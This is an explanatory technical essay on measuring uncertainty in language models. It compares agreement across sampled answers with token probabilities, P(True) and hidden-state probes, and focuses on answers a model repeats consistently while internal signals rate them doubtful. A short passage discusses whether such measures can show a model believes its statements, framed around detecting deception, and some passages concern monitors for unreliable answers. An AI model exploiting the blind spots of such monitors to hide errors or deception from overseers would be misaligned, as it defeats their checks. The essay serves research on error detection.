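# When a language model repeats an answer it is internally unsure of: comparing consistency across samples with probe and probability measures

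## What it means for a model to be consistent and uncertain at once

A large language model writes text one piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random, so its answers may differ when someone asks the same question many times. Researchers use the amount of variation as a rough measure of reliability, since a repeated answer seems more trustworthy than one that changes with every try. They also use internal measures, based either on the probabilities the model computes while producing an answer or on the internal numbers behind those probabilities. These internal measures do not always agree with the measure based on variation across answers.

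In an invented example, someone asks a model fifteen times which country spans the most time zones, and it answers Russia every time, sometimes in one word and sometimes in a full sentence. That is wrong, because Russia has eleven and France, with its overseas territories, has twelve. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, gives "Russia" a 40% chance of being right. The model's answer is therefore fully consistent across samples, even though the probe rates it as more likely wrong than right. The fifteen samples follow real practice. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error when fifteen random samples all mean the same thing as the answer the model gives with the randomness switched off.

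### From hidden states to a sampled answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token position, called a hidden state. To choose the next token, the model compares the last layer's hidden state at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a raw score, or logit. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case with a hidden state of two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and a vocabulary of four tokens. A token with the stored vector (2.0, 1.0) scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

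The softmax function then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user controls. In the toy case, the leading token gets a probability of 0.637 at temperature 1, 0.869 at 0.5, and 0.453 at 2, although the underlying scores are the same each time. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. It can instead always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Under fixed conditions, greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so fifteen greedy runs provide no more information than one.

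How often a model repeats an answer depends partly on the sampling temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1. The chance of drawing the leading answer fifteen times in a row is 0.9¹⁵, about 21%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises the leading answer's probability to 0.988 and the chance of fifteen in a row to 83%, although the model hasn't changed. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that whatever confidence a model has must be in its weights, yet the spread of its answers depends on a setting the user chooses. Discarding all but the most likely tokens before sampling has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and an extreme setting nearly guarantees identical answers. Keeling and Street suggest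 temperature 1 with no tokens discarded as the least arbitrary choice. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, a common setting in this literature, so their fifteen identical answers out of fifteen are weaker evidence of a settled answer than they would be at temperature 1.

### The measures, with numbers

Sample agreement is the share of randomly sampled answers to one question that mean the same thing. If twelve of fifteen answers are Russia and three are France, sample agreement is 0.8. Semantic entropy is a related score that measures how widely the answers are spread across groups with different meanings. It is zero when all the answers agree.

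Token-probability uncertainty covers any score computed from the probabilities that the model gives to its output tokens. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also uses the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, which is 0.637 − 0.202 = 0.435 in the toy case above. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) points out that these scores have a weakness with longer answers, because multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller number. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each come to about 0.000014. If a model splits its probability between "Russia" (0.5), "It's Russia" (0.3) and "The Russian Federation" (0.2), every sample gives the same answer, so sample agreement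 is 1.0, but the likeliest wording has a probability of only 0.5. Some consistent answers will have a low probability only because the model can word them in several ways.

P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Many researchers divide it by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so probabilities of 0.6 for "True" and 0.2 for "False" give a P(True) of 0.75.

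A probe takes a hidden state as input and returns a score. Researchers train a correctness probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong. The simplest probes do the same sort of arithmetic as the output layer, with different weights. If a probe has the invented weights (−1.0, 1.2), the toy hidden state (1.0, 0.5) from earlier gives a weighted sum of −0.4, which the logistic function converts to 0.40. The same hidden state that made one token the clear favourite now gives an estimated 40% chance that the answer is right. The two results don't have to match because the weights differ, so a model can be consistent and uncertain at once.

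AUROC and calibration are two further ways to evaluate the measures themselves. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Ten wrong answers and ten right ones form 100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so a detector that scores the wrong answer as more suspect in 83 of them has an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, of fifty answers given 80% confidence, forty should be right.

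Good calibration alone proves little. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give the example of a predictor that always reports the model's overall accuracy. If the model is right 70% of the time and the predictor always outputs 0.7, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. They also show that calibration holds only for the mix of questions on which it was measured. The probe in the time-zone example may therefore be well calibrated over all of the model's answers but badly calibrated on those the model repeats fifteen times. If so, its 40% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the repeated answer is correct.

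### Three questions inside the word "uncertain"

Sample agreement and semantic entropy directly test whether a model would say something else if asked again. Token probabilities are also relevant, since the software uses them to choose each token at random. The results hold only for the same prompt and settings. Bao and colleagues show a competition maths problem that Qwen3-8B solved correctly in its original wording. When they put the problem in seven other forms with the same meaning, including a table of options, a dialogue and a Chinese translation, the model gave the right option twice, the same wrong option three times, and no usable answer twice.

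Whether an answer is likely to be wrong depends on the world as well as the model, and a correctness probe is designed to estimate it. P(True) comes from asking the model itself whether its answer is true. Sample agreement and token probabilities can also predict error, but we can only tell how well by testing them on answers of known correctness, and the results vary. Matta and colleagues took sixteen samples per question on a hard factual benchmark and got an AUROC of 0.825 from agreement, against 0.596 for P(True) and 0.559 for confidence the model stated in words. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the reverse order on 99 easier trivia questions, where stated confidence reached 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, and agreement only 0.765 and 0.790. They drew just three extra samples,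 so their agreement score could take only four values, which probably explains part of the gap. Neither result supports a general ranking of these measures.

None of the measures settles whether the model believes what it says, which is the question that matters most for deception, because a lie requires a speaker who believes the statement is false. Matta and colleagues distinguish how often a model generates an answer from its credence, the degree of belief it would have in that answer if its beliefs were coherent. Consistency methods infer credence from frequency, a premise they describe as "usually tacit". Their own data cast doubt on this premise. They compared agreement on two-step questions with agreement on the second step alone, after supplying the answer to the first. The model should be at least as confident on the shorter task, yet agreement fell on 31% of the questions. Either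 the model's beliefs are incoherent or agreement does not reflect them.

Probes do not resolve the difficulty. Keeling and Street accept that hidden states carry information about which statements are true, and find it plausible that models have credences, but they call the evidence inconclusive. A classifier could detect truth from states that are not beliefs, such as, in their example, a desire that happens to correlate with the facts. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) add that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

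In the time-zone example, the model seems unlikely to give a different answer if asked again. If the probe is well calibrated on such answers, there is a 60% chance that the answer is wrong. Whether the model believes that Russia has the most time zones is still unknown.

### One phrase for several quantities

The phrase "internal confidence" is common in the research papers, but it has no fixed meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use it for agreement across sampled responses, which other papers contrast with internal measures. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses it for the average probability of the tokens in the answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether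 it can answer a question, combined over many layers and token positions. Because these measures differ, two papers can report opposite findings about "internal confidence" without contradicting each other.

From here on, "internal measure" means token-probability uncertainty, P(True) or a probe on hidden states, not sample agreement. An answer is consistent but internally uncertain if the model repeats it in every sample and a stated internal measure falls below a stated threshold. With the probe, the answer "Russia" qualifies at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3.

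### The four combinations

| | Internal measure above the threshold | Internal measure below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer in every sample** | Both signals favour the answer. It may still be a confident mistake. | Repetition favours the answer and the internal measure does not. The time-zone case belongs here. |
| **Answers vary** | Often a question with several good answers. | Both signals advise caution. |

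The bottom-left cell makes sense because a model that can solve a problem may have several correct ways to solve it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues started from the idea that a model's answers vary less when it knows the answer than when it is making one up. This had some predictive power, but larger models, which solved harder programming problems, often solved them in several different correct ways. They concluded that the spread of answers was not a robust sign of whether a model knows the answer.

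The number of answers in each cell depends heavily on the threshold. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar grid to compare confidence stated in words with confidence inferred from behaviour. With a cutoff of 0.5, 90 of 831 items had low stated and high behavioural confidence, and 9 had the reverse. This imbalance is weak evidence of hedging, because in eight of the nine experimental conditions stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so no item there could count as high in stated confidence. The difference between the two scores averaged only −0.006.

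*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by whether the model can produce the right answer under direct prompting and by how certain it is of the wrong one. Models were highly certain of 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite having the knowledge. Because the scheme measures certainty with a single score, it can't represent an answer that the model repeats consistently but a probe rates as uncertain. Liu and colleagues come closer to describing this case by comparing a model's output probabilities with a probe. They call it "confabulation" when the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, both old and small models, most disagreements between the two measures arose where one of them was uncertain. Cases where both were confident but disagreed were rare on two of the three datasets.

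The top-right cell matters because a person who relies on repetition cannot tell it apart from the rest of the top row, and that row contains plenty of errors. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Those numbers are tiny, but larger tests show the same weakness. Tan and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones, using Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. The AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46 for self-consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing. This is nearly inevitable, because an error that never varies has an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary and so look more suspect than the error. A probe trained on the same dataset also did worse on the repeated errors, but its AUROC was still 0.79.

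Better models do not obviously reduce the problem. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, which are now old, and found that errors that varied across samples became much rarer with size. Self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a related pattern in newer models working as agents. It counts an agent as consistent when repeated runs at a task produce at most two distinct sequences of actions. Consistent agents were right more often overall, but this reversed on the hard tasks. There, automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong, and about 70% of those 52 were genuine errors.

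An internal measure can help only where it disagrees with consistency. It can't catch a repeated mistake in the top-left cell, where the model is both consistent and internally confident. Answers in the top-right cell, which are consistent but internally uncertain, are not necessarily wrong. If the probe's 40% is accurate, four in ten such answers are correct, and a monitor that rejected them all would reject those correct answers too.

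## Measuring consistency across samples

To call an answer consistent but internally uncertain, researchers first have to show that the model repeats it. They fix the prompt, choose the number of samples and the temperature, extract the answer from each sample, decide which answers mean the same thing, and compute a score. Every step involves a choice, so two teams can get different consistency scores from the same model on the same question.

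### From a prompt to a score

The prompt includes the question and any instructions about length and format. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked for one short sentence and changed only the random seed between samples. They drew ten answers at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. These settings have become a common default, and *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, still uses them.

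Farquhar and colleagues drew one more answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt and marked it right or wrong. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that the entropy and the mark then describe different distributions of answers. It reports higher AUROCs when the marked answer comes from the most probable group of samples. The same mismatch could spoil a study of repeated answers if the researcher marks a different answer from the one the model repeats. Tan and colleagues avoided this by requiring all fifteen samples to match the greedy answer.

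Extraction is easy when the answer is a number or an option letter. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) used a parser that took the final number from each solution to a maths problem and treated 26 and 26.00 as equal. Longer text is harder to compare because a model that writes a biography twice may cover family in one version and career in the other, and that difference doesn't show how well the model knows the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each GPT-4 biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

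Once the answers are in groups, sample agreement is the share in the largest group. Semantic entropy uses all the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it to stop differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. If $p(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$, then

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

For ten samples that split 8–2, this is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.179 + 0.322, or about 0.50.

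| Split of ten samples | Sample agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 8–2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the answer is Russia in five samples and a different country in each of the other five, agreement is still 0.5 but entropy rises to 1.50.

The formula also works with the model's own probabilities instead of counts. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if each wording counts separately and 0.33 if the two Paris answers are grouped together. Farquhar and colleagues found that counts work about as well, which helps when a provider does not reveal probabilities.

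The two versions can differ when every sample agrees. With counts, the single group has a share of 1, so the entropy is zero. The 2024 probability version also gives zero, because it rescales the group probabilities to sum to one. The original 2023 estimator does not rescale them, so if all the samples agree but their distinct wordings have a combined probability of only 0.6, it gives −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Using this estimator as a consistency measure therefore mixes token-probability uncertainty into the score, which makes a later comparison with an internal measure harder to interpret.

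Some published scores resemble sample agreement but use a different scale. Hobelsberger and colleagues average the similarity of every pair of answers without grouping them. With a perfect similarity test, an 8–2 split has 29 matching pairs out of 45, so it would score 0.64, while its sample agreement is 0.8. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples to make runs of different sizes comparable. This puts every score between 0 and 1, but a 4–1 split scores 0.31 and an 8–2 split 0.22, although the proportions are the same. It is safer to compare only runs with equal numbers of samples.

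### Deciding which answers mean the same

A test of whether answers mean the same thing can wrongly separate equivalent answers, which makes a model with a settled answer look unsure. It can also merge different answers, which makes a model that keeps changing its answer look consistent. The second error matters more here, because an internal measure may detect real doubt that the consistency score missed, and the error then looks like a disagreement between the two measures.

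Exact match, usually applied after removing capitals and punctuation, works for numbers and option letters but counts "Russia" and "It's Russia" as different answers. This may matter little when answers are short. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which compares answers across prompts and models to find errors, replaced exact match with a test of meaning on two sets of factual questions, and the AUROC of every agreement-based method fell by 0.011 to 0.026. In an audit of 200 pairs that the new test had merged, 8% had clearly been merged wrongly.

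That new test was mutual entailment, which Kuhn and colleagues had used in the original method. A small language model reads the question with each of two answers and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It then repeats the comparison in the other direction. The two answers count as the same only if each implies the other. The question is included because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and implies nothing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand and found the test 92.7% accurate on trivia and 95.5% on reading comprehension. To save time, their algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group, so a single wrong classification can put an answer in the wrong group.

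Entailment can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about a television service's launch date, which some samples gave as 1 October 1998 and others as 1998. Because the year does not imply the full date, the method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. For *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) built 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence with the same meaning. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29. This is compatible with the 92.7%, because Hoche and colleagues chose hard pairs and reported an average score rather than a rate of wrong verdicts.

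The same kind of test is far too lenient on computer code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that the test put all the samples in one group for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts, so semantic entropy barely varied and predicted errors no better than chance. Grouping programs by functional equivalence produced many more groups.

The third common test uses embeddings. A model turns each answer into a vector, and two answers count as the same if the angle between their vectors is small enough. Answers on the same topic in similar words have similar vectors even when they contradict each other. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers, changed only the key fact, and found an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is identical.

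This weakness may have inflated some recent counts of repeated errors. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) grouped answers by embedding similarity, with thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95 depending on the dataset. Among the questions that produced a hallucination, the share whose answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Two summaries that differ in a single number could easily be similar enough to share a group, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that this happened. On the financial summaries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, while an entropy computed from the same similarity scores without grouping reached 0.750. On handwritten cheques, the AUROCs were 0.500 and 0.774. The samples evidently differed in ways that the grouping discarded. The pattern did not hold for GPT-4.1-mini on the summaries,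 where the ungrouped version scored only 0.468.

Hoche and colleagues propose replacing the test of whether answers are the same with an embedding model that reads the question along with the answer. They trained the model on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. Using it in existing methods, without changing their scoring formulas, improved results in 120 of 126 test settings. The best version averaged an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

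Human judgement is the obvious standard for these tests. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, generated ten responses to each of 100 prompts and had 2,976 people rate pairs of them for similarity on a six-point scale. They compared these ratings with automatic scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. For single pairs, the best automatic score overall reached 0.75. For a response's similarity to the rest of its set, sentence-embedding similarity and a combination of sixteen token-based scores fitted to the human ratings both reached about 0.8. Semantic entropy did worse than both.

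Automatic scores also agreed less with human ratings on realistic prompts. For Llama's responses, embedding similarity correlated with human ratings at 0.91 on reading-comprehension questions and at 0.70 on prompts from real chatbot users. Wu and colleagues conclude that automatic scores are too imperfect to replace human raters. However, their participants rated degrees of similarity, whereas measuring sample agreement requires a yes-or-no judgment about each pair of answers. A correlation of 0.8 therefore cannot be converted into a rate of wrong groupings. Anyone building a monitor would need to check by hand a sample of the pairs it merged and the pairs it separated.

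### What a run of identical answers proves

Even if the sameness test works perfectly, the chance that all fifteen samples agree depends on the temperature. For a one-token answer with only one alternative, halving the temperature squares the answer's odds. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 therefore raises the chance of fifteen identical samples from 21% to 83%.

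The same calculation can also be used to estimate an answer's probability from the samples. If an answer has probability $p$, all fifteen draws produce it with probability $p^{15}$, which falls below 5% when $p$ is below 0.05^(1/15), or about 0.82. Fifteen matching answers therefore give a 95% lower bound of about 0.82 on $p$, but only at the temperature used for sampling. If that temperature was 0.5, the odds at temperature 1 are the square root of the sampled odds. Odds of 4.5 to 1 become 2.1 to 1, and the bound falls to 0.68.

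| Identical samples | Sampling temperature | Lower bound at that temperature | Lower bound at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 15 of 15 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 15 of 15 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

So ten samples at temperature 1 are better evidence of a settled answer than fifteen at temperature 0.5. A bound of 0.95 at temperature 1 requires 59 identical samples.

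Identical answers are weaker evidence of a high probability when there are more alternatives. If nine equally likely alternatives share the remaining probability, fifteen identical answers at temperature 0.5 are compatible with a probability of only 0.41 at temperature 1, where the model would give some other answer more often than not. Nucleus sampling can also exclude an alternative completely. At the usual setting of 0.9, if the leading token has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only one the software can draw, however many samples it takes.

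Part of the apparent conflict between consistency and uncertainty comes from the sampling settings. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, and a monitor treats anything below 0.85 as uncertain. At temperature 0.5, the model has a 40% chance of giving that answer fifteen times in a row, which the monitor would report as consistent but internally uncertain. At temperature 1, the chance is only 3.5%. The two measures don't conflict, because they describe the same distribution at different temperatures. Sampling at temperature 1 without discarding tokens removes the mismatch, as does computing the token probability at the sampling temperature.

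This correction has no single form for an answer of several tokens, because the temperature acts on each token separately. It also cannot account for a low probe score, because a probe's output does not depend on the sampling temperature in this way.

A small sample also misses rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy from ten samples was on average lower than a reference value based on a hundred. The paper borrows a correction from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey missed. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 by meaning, the simplest form of the estimate is 4 × 10 / (10 − 3), or about 5.7 meanings instead of 4. The paper's refined version brought estimates closer to the reference for all five models and all four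 datasets. But when all ten answers agree, no answer appears only once, so the simple estimate stays at one meaning and the lower bounds in the table are more useful.

These calculations don't measure whether the answer is true. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty measures for language models are a form of clustering, which can show how stable the answers are but not whether they are right. Farquhar and colleagues had already limited their claims in a similar way. They designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they exclude errors that a model makes consistently.

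### Asking again and asking differently

Resampling keeps the prompt fixed, so it cannot reveal that an answer depends on the wording. Suppose a model outputs Russia with probability 0.99 under four wordings of the time-zone question and France with probability 0.99 under a fifth. Fifteen samples from one of the first four wordings will all be Russia 86% of the time, but one sample from each of the five wordings will give five identical answers only about 1% of the time. Such cases occur in practice, as when rewording the maths problem from Bao and colleagues changed Qwen3-8B's answer.

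A paraphrase can change the correct answer, which becomes Russia if the question is worded "Which country's mainland spans the most time zones?" A change of format can also make answer extraction fail, which looks like disagreement if nobody checks. Token probabilities and hidden states are specific to a prompt, so if the samples come from five wordings and the internal measure from only one, a mismatch may only reflect the change of wording. Drawing three samples under each of five wordings takes about as much compute as drawing fifteen from one prompt, and it lets a researcher report variation within and between wordings separately, with an internal measure for each wording.

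Few studies compare the two approaches directly. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing only as a possible extension. *Anchor and Check* reports an AUROC 0.023 higher than that of ten-sample semantic entropy for a method that compares answers across prompts and models. Because the method changes the model as well as the prompt, the gain is weak evidence that paraphrasing alone helps.

### What evaluations found about the settings

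Researchers disagree about how much the sampling settings matter. Kuhn and colleagues reported that temperature can have a significant effect. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues, a group of four that included the same three researchers, did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. Chen and colleagues speak of a "hyperparameter sensitivity crisis".

Pawar and colleagues tested 3 to 20 samples and temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Ten samples gave the best average AUROC across six text datasets, but the best number varied by dataset. *Anchor and Check* found no gain from ten samples over five on the three models where it compared them. For a detector that combined semantic and token-based scores, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 cut the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.461 on ambiguous trivia but increased it from 0.634 to 0.706 on questions that require combining several facts.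 Each of those two datasets had only about 200 questions, so chance may account for some of the difference.

The disagreement may be partly about what counts as an effect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a lower temperature makes every question look more consistent without changing their order. But the number of answers on which every sample agrees will change. When Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature, the share of questions combining several facts that had a single group of answers fell from 89% to 79%. Studies that count consistent but internally uncertain answers are therefore hard to compare unless their answers were sampled in the same way.

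Results for semantic entropy vary widely between studies. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Pawar and colleagues got between 0.481 and 0.624 on seven datasets with GPT-5.4. Newer models may repeat their mistakes more often, but the questions and the test for whether two answers match also changed, so the drop has no single clear cause.

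Arana and colleagues tested a simpler score than semantic entropy. Their score, answer instability, is the entropy of the extracted answers, computed without comparing their meanings. With five samples at temperature 0.7, its AUROC equalled that of semantic entropy for two Claude models, at 0.750 and 0.799, and was slightly higher for two GPT-4o models. However, their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match, so the two scores were nearly the same calculation, as the paper acknowledges. The result supports using simple matching for numbers and option letters, but it cannot show whether grouping by meaning helps with free text. Their best figure, 0.963 on prompts with a formatting rule, also needs care because the extracted "answer" was whether the output obeyed the rule, so extracting it already determined whether the output was correct.

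Disagreement between samples still separated reliable from unreliable answers well. The model was wrong in 40 of the 421 cases where all five samples agreed (9.5%) and in 61 of the 99 cases with any disagreement (61.6%). About 40% of all errors therefore came from cases where the samples agreed. But five samples are a weak test, because an answer with a probability of 0.8 at the sampling temperature appears in all five about a third of the time. Some of those 40 errors would probably have varied if Arana and colleagues had drawn more samples.

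## Measuring uncertainty inside the model

Anyone who can prompt a model can measure its consistency, but internal measures need more access. Token probabilities are available only if the provider returns them, and a probe needs hidden states, which in practice means running the model on one's own hardware. The measures also describe different things, which affects how to interpret a disagreement between one of them and the samples.

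### Token probabilities

If a model answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Because this product shrinks with length, many researchers average the log probabilities of the tokens instead. When the average is converted back to a probability, an answer of fifty tokens at 0.8 scores 0.8, the same as a single token at 0.8. However, averaging hides uncertainty about one part of the answer. Suppose a model answers the time-zone question in 21 tokens, with a probability of 0.4 for the country's name and 0.99 for each of the others. The average is 0.95, although the model would replace the country's name with a different word in six samples out of ten. It is safer to score only the tokens that give the answer, if the monitor can find them.

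Entropy uses the whole distribution at one position instead of only the chosen token. It has the same formula as semantic entropy, with next-token probabilities in place of group shares, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the toy vocabulary of four tokens from earlier, entropy is 0.96 nats, and the maximum is ln 4, or 1.39. Entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities can rank answers differently. If one model splits its probability equally between Russia and France, the gap is zero and the entropy is 0.69. If another gives Russia 0.3 and seven other countries 0.1 each, the gap is 0.2 and the entropy is 1.97. The first model is therefore less certain than the second when measured by the gap, but more certain when measured by entropy.

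Like the probability of a whole answer, both scores can reflect a choice of wording rather than uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model might begin with "Russia" (0.5), "It's" (0.3) or "The" (0.2) and names Russia in every case. The entropy at the first token is 1.03 nats, the same as if the model had assigned those probabilities to three different countries. This can be remedied by grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, or by making the model answer with a single token from a fixed list.

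Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, used a fixed list of answer options to measure uncertainty in DeepSeek-v3.2, a large open-weight model from late 2025. Sun gave the model 12,032 exam questions with ten options each, read off the probability of each option's letter, and rescaled the ten probabilities to sum to one. Their entropy could range from 0 to 2.30 nats. It averaged 0.844 on the 7,306 questions the model got right and 1.567 on the 4,726 it got wrong. The highest probability averaged 0.554 on the questions it got right and 0.249 on those it got wrong. Sun used greedy decoding, so repeating a question would give the same letter every time, even when the probability was spread across many options.

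The two groups overlap a good deal, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.51 nats. Sun flagged an answer as uncertain if its entropy was above 0.8 or its highest probability was below 0.6. The model was right on 43% of the flagged questions and 89% of the others. That left 510 errors, 11% of the total, among the unflagged answers. Some of the separation came from differences between subjects rather than between individual questions. In history, the model got 14% right and the rule flagged 99% of its answers, while in engineering it got 75% right and the rule flagged 59%.

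The reported "entropy" may really be the negative logarithm of the top option's probability. For correct answers, its mean and standard deviation match those of the negative logarithm of the correct option's probability to six decimal places, though the two quantities would normally differ. Uncertainty was higher on wrong answers under either measure, but the 0.844 can't safely be compared directly with an entropy from another paper.

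The same threshold can also work very differently on another model. With looser thresholds, which flagged the same share of DeepSeek's answers, Sun found that Qwen3 30B was right on 73% of its flagged answers. Its overall accuracy implies about 80% on the rest, a much smaller gap than DeepSeek's. The probabilities may also be too high or too low. DeepSeek's highest probability averaged 0.43, although 61% of its answers were right. The probabilities of GPT-4o, an older model, were too high on four-option factual questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had to apply a temperature of 4.1 before they matched its accuracy. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.75 if the remaining 0.01 is all on one other option. A cutoff of 0.6 on raw probabilities would therefore be strict for DeepSeek and lenient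 for GPT-4o.

### P(True)

P(True) avoids splitting probability across different wordings of an answer, because the model judges the answer with a single token. But the model makes this judgment in a separate computation, after reading the question and the finished answer, and it could judge someone else's answer the same way. A low P(True) therefore shows how the model rates the answer on reading it, which may differ from its internal state when it wrote the answer.

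Some versions of P(True) also depend on sample agreement. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used a prompt with solved examples, each containing a question, the model's answer, several high-temperature samples and a mark for correctness. They explain that the examples teach the model that an answer is probably wrong when the samples vary. A repeated answer may therefore score high because it was repeated, so the score can't independently confirm it.

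P(True) has done poorly on recent reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four benchmarks. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.567, against 0.673 for the average token entropy over the chain of thought. Counting the tokens the model generated did better than either, at 0.686, because wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning. When they compared only outputs of similar length, the AUROC for token count fell to 0.524, while entropy lost 0.015 and P(True) 0.011. Tests of internal measures on reasoning models should therefore include output length as a baseline.

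### Building a probe

The first step in training a probe is to collect answers and save the hidden states that produced them. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, studied the whole procedure by changing one design choice at a time. They took about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets, had the models answer with greedy decoding, and trained the probes on 80% of the answers. Probes need few labelled answers. On Qwen3-8B, performance improved little beyond 128 to 256.

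The next step is to mark each answer right or wrong. A program can count how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, or a second language model can judge whether the two mean the same thing. Srey and colleagues compared both methods with a human annotator on 100 answers per dataset. On science questions, a common word-overlap score agreed with the human on 55% of answers, and the second model agreed on 94%. On trivia questions, the figures were 85% and 98%. Probes trained on the second model's labels also performed best. Poor labels add noise and also change what a probe estimates. A probe trained on word-overlap labels partly predicts whether the model will phrase its answer like the reference.

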